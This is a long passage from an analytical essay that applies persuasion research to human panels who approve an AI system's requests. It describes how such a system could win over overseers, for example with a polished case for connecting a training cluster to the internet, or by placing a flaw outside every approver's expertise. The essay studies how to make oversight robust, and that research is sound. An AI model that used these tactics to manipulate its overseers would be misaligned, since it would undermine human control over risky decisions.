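The classic evidence for backlash is a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same mixed evidence on whether it deters murder, and both sides reported that their views had become more extreme. The experiment had no control group and relied on people's own accounts of how their views had changed. Andrew Guess and Coppock repeated it with 682 people, but assigned the evidence at random and also measured attitudes directly. In that experiment and two similar ones, on the minimum wage and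 global warming, Coppock found no group that moved away from the evidence.

Coppock randomly placed some participants in a contentious setting before showing them information about global warming, and their views still moved in the direction of the information. This tested the objection that surveys miss backlash because the people filling them in are calm and backlash occurs only in conflict.

Studies of false beliefs have also come to find that backlash is rare. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting a political falsehood could strengthen belief in it. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood later tested more than fifty corrections and found no case of this, and Nyhan and Reifler worked with them on further studies that found backlash to be rare. Coppock thinks it has probably happened at times but is not the norm. That seems right, so a company should not choose approvers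 in the hope that an argument will repel some of them.

Coppock's 2019 draft of *Persuasion in Parallel* suggests that backlash seems familiar because people confuse disliking a message with being unmoved by it. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a progressive's uncle argues for a border wall over Thanksgiving dinner. The progressive's liking for the uncle drops from 90 to 8 out of 100, and support for the wall slips from 2 to 1, because the wall now seems like something that bad people want. But support for spending on other border security rises from 20 to 25, because the uncle mentioned some real threats. The distinction matters to anyone who has to approve an AI system's requests, because a lawyer who calls the system's document pushy in a meeting may still have become more willing to sign.

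Motivated reasoning may still be compatible with these findings. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a written discussion of the book, the political scientist Andrew Little said that the theory should never have been taken to predict backlash. In his models, motivated reasoning often weakens the effect of information, but it is hard to get it to reverse that effect. Another critic, John Sides, asked whether persuasion should still count as parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other. If Little is right, motivated reasoning would produce roughly that pattern. A panel would then have one member who moves more slowly than the rest but can still be persuaded by a strong enough argument.

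### Different priors and different readings

Coppock explains parallel movement with *Bayes' rule*, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In its simplest form,

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Three approvers might put the chance that a request is safe at 20%, 50% and 80%, then read a document that each considers twice as likely to exist if the request is safe as if it is unsafe. All three double their odds, which raises their estimates to 33%, 67% and 89%, unequal increases of 13, 17 and 9 percentage points.

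Whether two groups moved equally can depend on how the change is measured. Between 2001 and 2019, support for same-sex marriage rose by 28 percentage points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans. But relative to each party's starting level, support rose more among Republicans (76%) than among Democrats (65%).

The three approvers above disagree about whether the request is safe but agree on how strongly the document supports it, so a persuader can move them together. They would react differently if they disagreed about what the document was evidence of. A manager might take a long, polished case for connecting the cluster to the internet as a sign that the system had been thorough. A security engineer who has seen polished cases for bad ideas might think such a case equally likely whether the request is safe or dangerous. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the engineer's estimate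 wouldn't change. This reaction can be perfectly consistent with Bayes' rule. Coppock gives the example of a conspiracy theorist who sees footage of a Moon rocket and thinks it is just what NASA would broadcast if the landings were fake.

So the variety that would protect a panel is in how its members interpret evidence. Coppock believes that people interpret political information in much the same way, and his experiments support this for ordinary political arguments. They provide much less evidence about technical documents, which readers with different training may well interpret differently.

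### What group averages leave out

Coppock notes in his dissertation that experiments of this kind measure average effects on groups, not effects on individuals. Suppose an argument moves half of all Democrats by 20 points and the other half not at all, and does the same to Republicans. The two parties move in parallel, by 10 points on average, even though the argument has no effect on half of the possible approvers. Party affiliation would not help identify these people, but a random panel of three would include at least one of them seven times out of eight.

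The most important gap in the evidence is whether traits other than party affect how people react to an argument. Members of different parties move in parallel, so party is a poor way to choose people who react differently, but such people may still exist. James Druckman, another critic, pointed out that established theories of persuasion predict that reactions depend on people's ability and motivation to think an argument through, and that the book doesn't explore this. The advertising study didn't explore it either, because Coppock, Hill and Vavreck spent their budget on many short surveys, which left no room for questions about personality or need for cognition.

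If Republicans move further than Democrats on some question, partisanship may not be the cause. The cause may be something that correlates with partisanship, such as age, occupation or trust in a particular newspaper. A company that recruited a Republican because of this difference could easily pick one who lacks the trait that produced it.

Diana Mutz also suggested that information may be old news to some readers, or may address an aspect of the question that only some of them care about. In the patch document, the figures on unpatched flaws may be new to the lawyer and familiar to the engineer, and this difference in knowledge would make them react differently to the same paragraph. She also recalled old studies in which longer messages persuaded more even when the extra length added nothing. That result is uncomfortably close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found about AI systems that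 make a great many claims.

### Cues and manipulation

The clearest case of people reacting in opposite directions involves group cues. Coppock (2025), reviewing another book on partisanship, reanalysed its experiments and found that learning that a party backs a policy raises support among that party's voters and lowers it among its opponents. A politically mixed panel would be very well protected against such a message. Sides and Eunji Kim both suspected that most real political messages contain such cues, which would help explain why the American parties have moved apart on many issues even though they react alike in experiments.

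The persuader decides what goes into the message, so an AI system that has to persuade every approver can leave out anything that ties its request to one faction, even if it would sway some of the panel, and rely on information that works on all of them. A mixed panel may therefore change how the system argues more than how often it succeeds.

The system can't leave out its own identity so easily. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried over three rounds of conversation to move people from an economic misconception to the view held by most academic economists. People who believed the model was politically biased were harder to convince. Approvers who see a system as belonging to a rival camp may therefore discount what it writes, even when it is correct. The persuader's demographic background appears to matter less. *Shared demographic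 characteristics do not reliably facilitate persuasion in interpersonal conversations* drew on eight experiments about transphobia, abortion, immigration and hostility between parties, and found that people were not reliably more open to persuasion by someone demographically similar to them.

Coppock's experiments used arguments like those in newspapers and campaign videos, so the finding of parallel movement doesn't extend to flattery, pressure, threats or offers of favours. Approvers could differ greatly in whether they are swayed by flattery, and a panel might benefit from that, but the difference wouldn't necessarily follow ideology.

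### Conversations with AI in three countries

Most of these experiments used a fixed text or video. A conversation might affect groups less evenly, since each person can raise objections and hear a reply. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied this in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each American participant exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for one of the two main candidates and was told to be respectful and keep to facts (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

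Participants rated their preference between the two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The main result is the difference in final preference between people whose model supported one candidate and people whose model supported the other, adjusted for their initial preference. In Canada and Poland, some participants talked to a model instructed to avoid facts and evidence.

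| Country | Participants, all versions | Gap with facts | Gap without facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 points | not tested |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

The gap combines the pull of two opposed models, so each model's own effect was smaller, perhaps half as large.

Without facts, the gap shrank by 59% in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Most of the models' effect therefore seems to have come from the sort of information Coppock's claim covers, not from charm or pressure. This is still a concern, because people can find false or selective facts just as convincing, and a persuader who relies on facts can use the same ones on everybody.

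Starting preference made only a modest difference to the gap. In the United States, the gap was about 2.1 points for people one standard deviation closer to Kamala Harris than the average, and about 3.7 for people equally far towards Donald Trump. In Canada and Poland, the estimates had the same sign but could easily be due to chance. Lin and colleagues report that American participants changed their candidate preference mainly when the model opposed their candidate, since committed supporters had little room to move further towards their own side. Shifts in how Americans said they would vote were about the same for both camps. These results give no sign that talking to an AI system moves opposing groups in opposite directions.

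A smaller experiment was about a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs. Among 99 strong opponents, those who talked to a model arguing for legalisation ended up about 15 points more favourable, on a 100-point scale, than those in the control group. Among strong supporters, a model arguing against legalisation lowered support by about 6 points. Since the two groups heard opposite arguments, it is unclear whether opponents were easier to persuade or the case for legalisation was better.

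There are good reasons to doubt that culture explains why Canadians and Poles moved more than three times as far as Americans. Canada is in most respects culturally closer to the United States than to Poland, yet the Canadian and Polish results are almost identical. The Americans were also asked about Harris and Trump, two of the best-known people in politics, and many had firm opinions of them already. Starting preference and the experimental conditions together accounted for 94% of the variation in final preference in the United States, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland, which left much less for any argument to change.

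The experiments also differed in other ways. In the United States, half of the conversations were about the candidates' personal qualities, whereas in Canada and Poland they were about the policy issue the participant thought most important. The elections took place in different years, and the researchers used different sets of models. To isolate the effect of culture, researchers would have to present the same request and argument to people in several countries who began with similar opinions.

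Lin and colleagues also looked for the traits that best predicted whose views would shift. In Canada the strongest predictor was trust in AI, and in Poland it was age, with older people shifting less. Nobody had predicted these results, and a referee in the study's published *Peer Review File* asked the team to label such analyses as exploratory and correct for the number of comparisons. The referee also noted that people who agree to chat with an AI system for several minutes may be unusually open to it. But as Nature Asia (2025) reported, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still succeeded.

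### Evidence on culture

Psychologists have compared cultures more directly, though seldom with arguments resembling a case for approval. In 1996 Rod Bond and Peter Smith combined 133 experiments from 17 countries that used Solomon Asch's test of conformity. In this test a person says which of several lines matches another in length, after hearing people working for the experimenter all give the same wrong answer. Conformity was higher in countries with more collectivist values, where people tend to define themselves by the groups they belong to. In the United States it had declined since the 1950s. Because these experiments tested pressure from a visible majority, they are much more relevant to panels whose members learn how the others intend to vote than to whether a document convinces members who read it alone.

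In a 1999 study, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students in Poland and the United States whether they would take part in a survey without pay. They first prompted the students to consider either how often they themselves had agreed to such requests or how often their classmates had. Both prompts influenced students in both countries, but past behaviour had more influence on the Americans and classmates' behaviour had more on the Poles. Students' individualist or collectivist outlook explained most of this difference, and their nationality explained less. A company that wanted approvers who respond to different appeals would therefore do better to ask about their outlook than their nationality.

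In 1994, Sang-Pil Han and Sharon Shavitt found something closer to the interaction that a mixed panel needs. Advertisements that promised a personal benefit were more persuasive in the United States than in South Korea, and advertisements that promised a benefit to family or group were more persuasive in Korea. The difference was strong for products that people buy and use with others, but much weaker for products they use alone. This resembles the table in which argument X suits type A and argument Y suits type B, and it has the same weakness, because an advertiser can mention both benefits. Similarly, an argument for connecting the cluster could promise each researcher quicker results and the whole company better security.

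All three are fairly old, and many famous findings of that period have not held up. In 2018 a collaboration called Many Labs 2 repeated 28 psychological experiments with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. About half of the original findings replicated. Effect sizes varied much more between experiments than between samples, and they differed little between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and the rest. The effects that did vary between samples were mostly the larger ones. Few of the 28 experiments tested persuasion, so they can't rule out the kind of cultural differences that Han and Shavitt described, but they do make it unwise to assume large differences without measuring them.

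Culture may still affect who consents to what by affecting people's initial views. Two people from different countries may disagree strongly about how much risk a company should take with its models but react similarly to a paragraph about firewalls.

### What parallel movement does to a panel

Suppose each approver rates a request from 0 to 100 and consents at 50 or above. A lawyer starts at 20, a manager at 35 and an engineer at 45. An argument that adds 12 points to everyone brings them to 32, 47 and 57, so only the engineer consents, and the request fails if approval must be unanimous. Three engineers who start at 45 would all reach 57, and the request would pass.

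An argument that adds 30 points brings the mixed panel to 50, 65 and 75, so everyone consents, as the three engineers would. The mixed panel did better against the weaker argument even though its members always reacted the same way.

When everyone moves by the same amount, the shift needed to win the whole panel is

approval threshold − lowest starting position

This margin is 30 points for the mixed panel and 5 for the three engineers. The manager and the engineer contribute nothing to it, because any argument strong enough for the lawyer has already won the other two. A panel of three people who all start at 20 would have the same margin of 30, and so would the lawyer alone. (A very sceptical member also blocks more good requests, which is a cost in false refusals.)

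In the same example, the three overseers' decisions are far from independent. Suppose 40% of the system's arguments are strong enough to add at least 5 points, 10% add at least 15, and 1% add at least 30. The engineer then consents to 40% of requests, the manager to 10% and the lawyer to 1%. If their decisions were independent, all three would consent to 0.04% of requests. But any argument that persuades the lawyer also persuades the other two, so all three consent to 1%, which is 25 times as many. This is still far better than having three engineers, who would all consent to 40%.

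Under a majority rule, the benefit nearly disappears. The system then has to persuade only the engineer and the manager, so its argument has to add 15 points. For a uniform panel with the same average starting position, about 33, it would have to add nearly 17.

A margin gives less protection against stronger arguments. A typical opinion piece in Coppock's experiments moved people by about five points, and a conversation in Canada or Poland moved them by perhaps twice as much as a good advertisement could. A margin of 30 points is well above these averages, but a panel faces the system's best argument rather than an average one, and the strong opponents in Massachusetts moved by 15 points in one short conversation.

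Real groups don't move by exactly the same amount either. If sceptics also move less, the panel is safer than the formula implies. Democrats, for example, began less favourable to the flat tax and moved half as far. If the lawyer moved half as far as the others, an argument that moved them 30 points would move the lawyer only 15, to 35, and the request would fail. If sceptics move more, as they may when supporters are already near the top of the scale, the margin is smaller than it appears.

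Political or cultural variety helps in this way only if panel members start from different positions on the requests they will see. A socialist and a libertarian may disagree about almost everything in the news but both start at 45 on whether to connect a training cluster to the internet. An argument that adds 12 points would then persuade both.

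## Personality, cognitive style and trust in AI

Party and nationality are indirect measures of how people think. A company could instead measure its approvers' thinking directly, using psychologists' questionnaires on personality, enjoyment of hard thinking and trust in AI. These traits could make some approvers harder to persuade in general (a person effect) or change which arguments persuade them (an interaction). Only an interaction is a reason to choose approvers who differ on these traits.

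### People who are easy to persuade by anything

Janis and Hovland (1959) drew the same distinction in *An Overview of Persuasibility Research*. They called a trait *unbound* if it affects how someone responds to every kind of persuasion (a person effect), and *bound* if it affects only some kinds (an interaction). A bound trait might make someone especially receptive to one topic, to threats of social disapproval, to logical argument, to a plain style or to speakers with authority.

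Janis and Hovland also described how to tell bound from unbound traits by writing one equation for each class of message, predicting from people's traits how much their opinions will change. An unbound trait has a sizeable weight in every equation, whereas a bound trait has a large weight in some and almost none in others. They warned that a trait can seem unbound because nobody has yet tested the kind of message for which it makes no difference. It might predict reactions to the mass media but not to conversation. The warning applies to a company that screens its approvers with written arguments and then lets an AI system talk to them.

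In 1992 the psychologists Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood pooled experiments on whether intelligence and self-esteem affect how easily people are persuaded in general. More intelligent people were harder to influence. People with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than people with low or high self-esteem.

If the candidates differ only in such a trait, the company should pick the resistant ones instead of mixing them. But someone who resists every argument also resists good ones. Suppose a resistant approver consents to 60% of safe requests and an ordinary one to 90%, and that they decide independently. Two resistant approvers would both consent to 36% of safe requests, compared with 81% for two ordinary ones. The company would much rather have approvers who are hard to mislead than ones who are hard to persuade of anything, and a habit of careful thinking is an obvious trait to look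 for.

### Understanding and accepting

William McGuire, a social psychologist, proposed in 1968 that a message has to pass two stages:

chance of being persuaded = chance of understanding the message × chance of accepting it once understood

A trait can make people more likely to take in a message but less likely to accept it. Suppose people with low, moderate and high self-esteem have chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 of taking in a message, and chances of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of then accepting it. Multiplying the two gives overall chances of persuasion of 0.16, 0.25 and 0.16, so the moderate group is the most likely to be persuaded. Rhodes and Wood explained their curve in roughly this way. People with low self-esteem seemed to take in too little of the message, and people with high self-esteem were too confident in their own opinions to give way.

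The formula also shows how cognitive style could make different arguments work on different approvers. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Approver | Argument | Understands it | Accepts it if understood | Consents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Complex | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Analytical | Simple | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Intuitive | Complex | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Intuitive | Simple | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

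The analytical approver sees through the simple argument but is often persuaded by the complex one, and the intuitive approver does the reverse. Assume again that two approvers decide independently once they have the argument. The persuader's best choice against two analytical approvers is the complex argument, which has a 0.20 chance of persuading both. The simple argument has a 0.36 chance of persuading two intuitive approvers. If there is one approver of each type, neither argument has more than a 0.09 chance of persuading both. The mixed pair is therefore harder to persuade than either uniform pair, which is the proposal's aim.

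This advantage is fragile because the intuitive approver resists the complex argument mostly by not understanding it, and language models are good at explaining things. If an explanation raises the chance of understanding from 0.3 to 0.9, and the chance of accepting the argument once understood stays at 0.7, the intuitive approver consents with probability 0.63. The complex argument then persuades both members of the mixed pair with probability 0.28, which is worse than the 0.20 for two analytical approvers.

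The persuader could also put both arguments in one document, with a simple summary followed by a technical annex, as many company documents do. If each argument works as well as it did alone, the mixed pair has a 0.35 chance of consenting, and two analytical approvers have a 0.26 chance.

McGuire's formula also assumes that a message can't persuade someone who doesn't understand it. That is reasonable in an experiment, where someone who misses the point keeps their old opinion. But a lawyer who can't follow an annex about packet filtering may sign off because it looks thorough.

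### Arguments and cues

Chaiken (1980) studied this kind of shortcut. In her *heuristic* view of persuasion, people often skip the details of a message and apply a simple rule, such as that experts are usually right. The *elaboration likelihood model*, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed at about the same time, makes a similar distinction. When people think a lot about the merits of what they have read, which the model calls "elaboration", the quality of the arguments largely decides whether they are persuaded, but when they think little, they rely on cues such as the writer's reputation.

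Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) tested how having a personal stake affects what persuades students, using a proposal to require a comprehensive examination for graduation. Some students believed the examination might affect them, and others believed it would come in too late. The researchers also varied the strength of the arguments and the expertise of the source. Students with a personal stake responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those without one responded mainly to the source's expertise.

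People also differ in how much they think when nothing forces them to. *Need for cognition* is a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, with statements such as "I prefer complex to simple problems". Briñol and Petty report in *Individual Differences in Attitude Change* that people who score high consistently examine persuasive messages more closely than people who score low. Macmillan's *Need for Cognition* summarises a 1983 experiment by Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris, in which high scorers favoured a comprehensive examination more after reading strong arguments for it than after reading weak ones. The strength of the arguments made less difference to low scorers.

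This is an interaction between person and argument, because low scorers preferred strong arguments less than high scorers did. A mixed panel would be safest if that preference reversed between the groups. Since both groups preferred strong arguments, a strong argument may still be the best choice against both kinds of approver.

Cues such as a source's fame come closer to reversing which approver is easier to persuade. A weak argument from a famous institute might work best on an approver who skims, and a strong argument from an unknown source on one who reads closely. But a persuader can appeal to both by attaching a famous name to the strong argument. The number of arguments can also act as a cue. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which people who seemed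 to be following simple rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. An AI system that makes many claims would therefore impress an intuitive approver with their number and give an analytical approver plenty to examine.

A clearer reversal involves *self-monitoring*, or how much people adjust their behaviour to those around them. Briñol and Petty cite a 1985 finding by Mark Snyder and Kenneth DeBono that advertisements about a product's image appealed more to high self-monitors, while advertisements about its quality appealed more to low self-monitors. The two groups counted different things as evidence. In the training cluster case, one approver might care how the company would look if it left known flaws unpatched, and another only about how much the patches would reduce the risk, but one document can again address both concerns.

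Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) doubted that arguments and cues work through separate mental routes. They argued that both are evidence, and that people draw conclusions from whatever evidence they have the energy to process. Experimenters had usually made the cues short and the arguments long, so people who were not trying hard used the cues. If they are right, "analytical" and "intuitive" approvers differ more in how much they will read than in what persuades them, and this difference would do little to hinder a persuader that supplies both a short and a long version of its case.

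### Strong arguments and sound ones

A company might still want approvers high in need for cognition because they tell strong arguments from weak ones. But *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) explains that in these experiments, Petty and Cacioppo called a message strong if people told to think about it had mostly favourable thoughts. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that this makes the theory hard to refute, because if a supposedly strong message failed to persuade careful readers, researchers could conclude that it had not been strong.

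Approvers can receive a harmful request that comes with a strong argument in this sense. The document about security patches is an example, since a reader who thinks hard about its contents will mostly have favourable thoughts. Someone who skims it might even be a little safer than someone who studies it. Analytical readers are safer only if they also think about what the document leaves out. The classic experiments compared arguments that seemed good on reflection with arguments that seemed bad, and did not test whether readers considered what was missing.

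Careful thought may also make a mistake harder to correct. According to Briñol and Petty, attitudes that people form through effortful thinking tend to be strong, because the thinking leaves them with supporting reasons. If an engineer spends a weekend reasoning her way to approving the connection, a colleague will probably find it harder to change her mind than if she had approved it on a hunch.

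### Approval as a demanding task

Cognitive style best predicts how much people think when the situation leaves that choice to them. According to the encyclopedia entry *Need for Cognition*, people with a low need for cognition can match the quantity and quality of high scorers' thinking when a task clearly demands effort. High scorers may not bother to think hard when a task demands little. Petty (2020) lists accountability, personal relevance, knowledge, repetition and freedom from distraction among the conditions that make thinking more likely.

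An approver who must sign a safety case, and may have to defend the signature later, has strong reasons to read it. If a company picked two high scorers and two low scorers on the questionnaire, all four could still read the document in much the same way. On the other hand, approvers who receive forty requests a week will skim most of them, whatever their questionnaire scores. Accountability and workload might therefore matter more than personality in how approvers read, and they would affect the whole panel at once.

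Caring about a decision can help people think better, but this depends on why they care. Johnson and Eagly (1989) pooled experiments in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* and found that people were harder to persuade when an issue touched their enduring values. When it affected an outcome they wanted, they were easier to persuade with strong arguments and, less consistently, harder to persuade with weak ones. An approver who regards caution about AI as a moral cause may therefore resist good and bad requests alike, while one who will have to deal with the consequences of a mistake has more reason to tell them apart.

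### Four weeks with a language model

Most of this research is decades old and used short written messages. The Talk2AI project used four weekly conversations, which is closer to the situation of an approver who deals with the same AI system week after week. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed the participants' self-reports. Each participant talked to one of four language models about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics, for ten exchanges a session, and answered questions about need for cognition, personality and trust in AI.

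Trust in language models was the strongest predictor of reported change. People who were more agreeable, more extraverted or higher in need for cognition also reported more change. The result for need for cognition is some evidence against the idea that people who enjoy thinking will resist persuasion. It fits the elaboration likelihood model if the arguments seemed good, but people who enjoy thinking might also just be more willing to say that a conversation made them think.

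Carrillo and colleagues fitted a statistical model with a separate baseline for each participant, which raises or lowers all four of that person's answers. The measured factors explained about 17% of the variance in reported opinion change, and adding the baselines brought the total to about 55%. So roughly 38% of the variance consisted of stable differences between people that the measured factors did not capture, and the other 45% was variation from week to week. After accounting for the measured factors, two answers from the same person have a correlation of about 0.46 (0.38 ÷ 0.83).

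It is tempting to read the 55% as the share of persuasion that depends on the person. Several features of the study stand in the way:

- The 17% isn't all personality. The measured factors also include the topic, the language model, age and education, the emotional tone of the conversation and the number of fallacies in it.
- Everyone kept the same topic and the same language model for all four weeks. A participant who reported a large change every time might be easy to persuade in general, or might have had a topic or a model that happened to suit them. The first is a person effect and the second an interaction, and the baselines combine them.
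- People have habits in using rating scales. Answers to the study's questions bunched at 0, 50 and 100, and typically moved by only about ten points from one week to the next. Someone who puts every slider near 50 looks just like someone who is moderately persuaded four times running.

Reported change also did not track conviction very closely. Participants who were highly convinced by their own initial arguments rarely became much less so, even though many said the conversations had altered their views. Carrillo and colleagues therefore treat the rating as a measure of how influenced participants felt, which may differ from a lasting change of belief.

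The rating also doesn't show which way a participant's opinion moved. Carrillo and colleagues explain in their description of the dataset that the models had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the participant's first argument and to keep to the subject. The instructions didn't give the models a conclusion to argue for. Two people who both answered 70 may have moved in opposite directions, so high scores on a panel wouldn't show that its members could be led to the same decision. Also, only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations, and those who did may have been unusually fond of talking to AI systems.

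The results contain one possible sign of interaction. When Carrillo and colleagues analysed the four language models separately, the measured factors explained 23% to 26% of the variance in reported change, compared with 17% for all four together. They conclude that persuasiveness depends on how a model's style, a user's traits and the topic combine. They may be right, but a statistical model with dozens of predictors will usually explain more of the variance in a quarter of the data than in all of it, because it has fewer cases to fit. The same caution applies to the figures for each topic, which were also all above 17%.

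The researchers also used a random forest (a program that averages many decision trees), which reached 34% for opinion change in cross-validation, which tests the program on answers it was not trained on. This protects better against overfitting. But each person supplied four conversations, and unless each split puts all four in either the training data or the test data, the program can learn to identify individuals by their age, education and questionnaire scores and predict that they will answer as they did before.

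The title's claim that language models can persuade "only" susceptible people goes further than these findings. The traits made participants somewhat more or less likely to report a change, but didn't divide them into people who can be persuaded and people who can't.

### Trust in AI as a moderator

The election experiments by Lin and colleagues avoid some of these problems because participants were randomly assigned and did not have to judge how far they had been persuaded.

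Lin and colleagues found that trust in AI was the best predictor of persuasion in Canada, where people with more trust shifted further, and that age was the best predictor in Poland. They identified these traits with a *causal forest*, which repeatedly splits participants into groups, choosing the splits that best separate people with large treatment effects from people with small ones. A trait counts as important if the forest often splits on it. The researchers then estimated the effects on participants they had held back from this step. The analysis included 19 characteristics in Canada, among them political orientation, education, religious belief and everyday use of AI, and 18 in Poland, where trust in AI was also included.

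The top trait differed between two otherwise similar experiments, so neither ranking deserves much weight alone. The Canadian ranking is more believable because it agrees with Talk2AI, which measured trust and persuasion quite differently. Age lacks this support because it was not a key factor for reported opinion change in the Talk2AI forest. Neither of Lin and colleagues' lists included need for cognition or the usual personality traits, so these experiments can't show whether cognitive style matters when people talk to an AI system.

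In Janis and Hovland's terms, trust in AI is a bound trait, since it concerns one kind of speaker. An approver who trusts AI too readily might still be very hard for a human salesman to persuade. But if every request comes from an AI system, trust acts as a person effect, making that approver easier to persuade on all requests. A persuader would need to find the right argument for an approver who cares about image, but not for one who trusts AI too readily.

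Choosing approvers with less trust would make the panel harder to persuade, at the cost of more false refusals. What the company really needs is approvers whose trust depends on whether the system is right, and general questionnaires about trust don't measure that. (Training approvers to judge AI output might help more than selecting them.)

Trust also changes with experience. Carrillo and colleagues cite research on AI advice in which people's earlier trust shaped their later trust. If the system that proposes connecting the cluster has made two hundred sensible recommendations over the past year, the engineer, the manager and the lawyer have all seen it be right and may all have become more willing to sign. Shared experience could therefore make every panel member easier to persuade at the same time, even if they started with very different attitudes to AI.

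### How much is the person and how much the match

To separate people's general persuadability from their susceptibility to particular arguments, researchers would need to put many different arguments to the same people and measure their actual decisions. None of these studies did that, so the share of persuasion due to each is unknown. In Talk2AI, stable differences among participants and the other measured factors together account for at most 55% of the variation in what people reported. This is only a loose limit, because the figure combines general persuadability, how well the topic suited each person, and rating habits.

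The evidence on particular traits is more useful, and it mostly points to person effects, meaning differences in how easily people are persuaded whatever the argument. Intelligence appears to make people harder to influence in general, while trust in AI appears to make them easier for an AI system to influence. Need for cognition (how much someone enjoys thinking hard) does affect how people respond to different arguments, but mainly by changing how much an argument's quality matters, not which argument works best.

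There is little evidence so far that people trust an AI more when its personality matches their own. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,000 people discussed a topic for a few minutes with a version of GPT-5 instructed to be extraverted or introverted and to argue for or against. Introverts and extraverts reacted similarly to the extraverted version, and introverts rated the introverted version as less trustworthy and less competent. These results give little reason to expect that an introverted overseer would be harder for an extraverted system to persuade. Agreement on the topic mattered far more, since participants found a system that shared their opinion more trustworthy and more persuasive. Earlier researchers found that written messages worked better when they matched the reader's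 personality, but Eder and colleagues note that the individual effects were small in one study of political advertisements.

Small interactions could still add up over many requests, and real reversals do exist, as with self-monitoring. A company choosing between two candidates with equally good judgment might reasonably prefer the one whose style differs from the rest of the panel. But on this evidence, it would be a mistake to pass over a careful reader with well-founded trust in AI for a more credulous one who thinks differently.

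## Expertise: whether specialists resist what persuades others

Knowledge of a subject could protect an approver in a way that enjoying hard thinking can't. Anyone who reads the patch document carefully can judge whether its conclusion follows from its premises, but only someone who knows firewalls can see that one of the premises is incomplete. Knowledge also supplies the counterarguments that a document leaves out. Both advantages are limited to the person's own field. The engineer who spots the gap in the filter may believe a false statement about the company's liability, while the lawyer may catch the false statement but miss the gap. If so, different arguments would work on specialists from different fields. Differences in party, nationality and personality mostly didn't have this effect.

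### Checking the whole argument or one part of it

Suppose every harmful request contains one flaw, which is equally likely to be technical, managerial or legal. A specialist notices 90% of the flaws in their own field and none in the others, and consents unless they notice one. Each specialist then consents to 70% of harmful requests. Three engineers all consent to about 67%, because none of them can see a managerial or legal flaw. An engineer, a manager and a lawyer all consent to only 10%. If their decisions were independent, all three would consent to 34%, so this is another case of negative covariance.

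The three specialists provide less protection than they seem to, because only one of them can find any given flaw. Three generalists who can each check the whole document would do about as well if each found just 54% of the flaws, provided that their misses were independent. The specialists would be useless under a majority rule, since the two who can't see the flaw would always outvote the one who can.

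A persuader can also choose where the flaw goes. If a quarter of flaws fall outside all three fields, the specialists consent to about a third of harmful requests, and a persuader that always puts the flaw there gets consent every time. In the patch example only the engineer is able to find the gap in the filter. The manager and the lawyer trust that part of the document, so on this request a panel of three protects the company no better than the engineer alone. (Specialists can also warn one another, which is a matter for the evidence on groups that confer.)

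### Policy professionals and newspaper articles

The experiment with Rand Paul's article on the flat tax was part of a larger study of whether people who work on policy are harder to persuade than the public. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, gave each participant one of several published opinion pieces, or none, and then asked everyone the same policy questions. All the pieces were libertarian. The others covered spending on the Amtrak railway, political attacks on climate sceptics, vouchers to replace government health care for veterans, and the benefits of Wall Street.

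The professionals included journalists, congressional staff, law professors, think-tank scholars and bankers. They received the same pieces as the public, except the one on climate. *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* gives the sample sizes as 3,571 members of the public and 2,181 professionals, rather than the 3,567 and 2,169 in the article's text. It also corrects the two averages below.

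| Article | Effect on the public | Effect on professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Veterans' health care | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Amtrak | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Flat tax | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Climate | 0.28 | not tested |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The figures are in standard deviations, on a scale combining four or five questions about each topic. On the four articles that both groups read, the public moved by 0.58 on average, about twice as far as the professionals. Chance could easily explain the gap between the groups for the Wall Street article, but not for the other three. In both groups, about half of the initial effect remained ten days later. Coppock and colleagues followed the public for thirty days and saw little further decline, but they did not contact the professionals again after the tenth day.

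Professionals' resistance to persuasion varied by topic. The researchers had chosen one main question for each article in advance. On the Amtrak question, professionals and the public both moved by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. On the veterans' health care question, the public moved by 0.77 points and professionals by 0.05.

It is unclear whether knowledge caused the difference. Coppock and colleagues had expected smaller effects among professionals, who have already heard more of the arguments and hold more stable opinions. But the professionals were also older, better educated and more attached to their parties. Less reading may explain part of the flat-tax result, since they spent about 46 seconds less on that article than the public did. It can't explain the result for veterans' health care, where they read for about 31 seconds longer and their opinions still changed much less than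 the public's.

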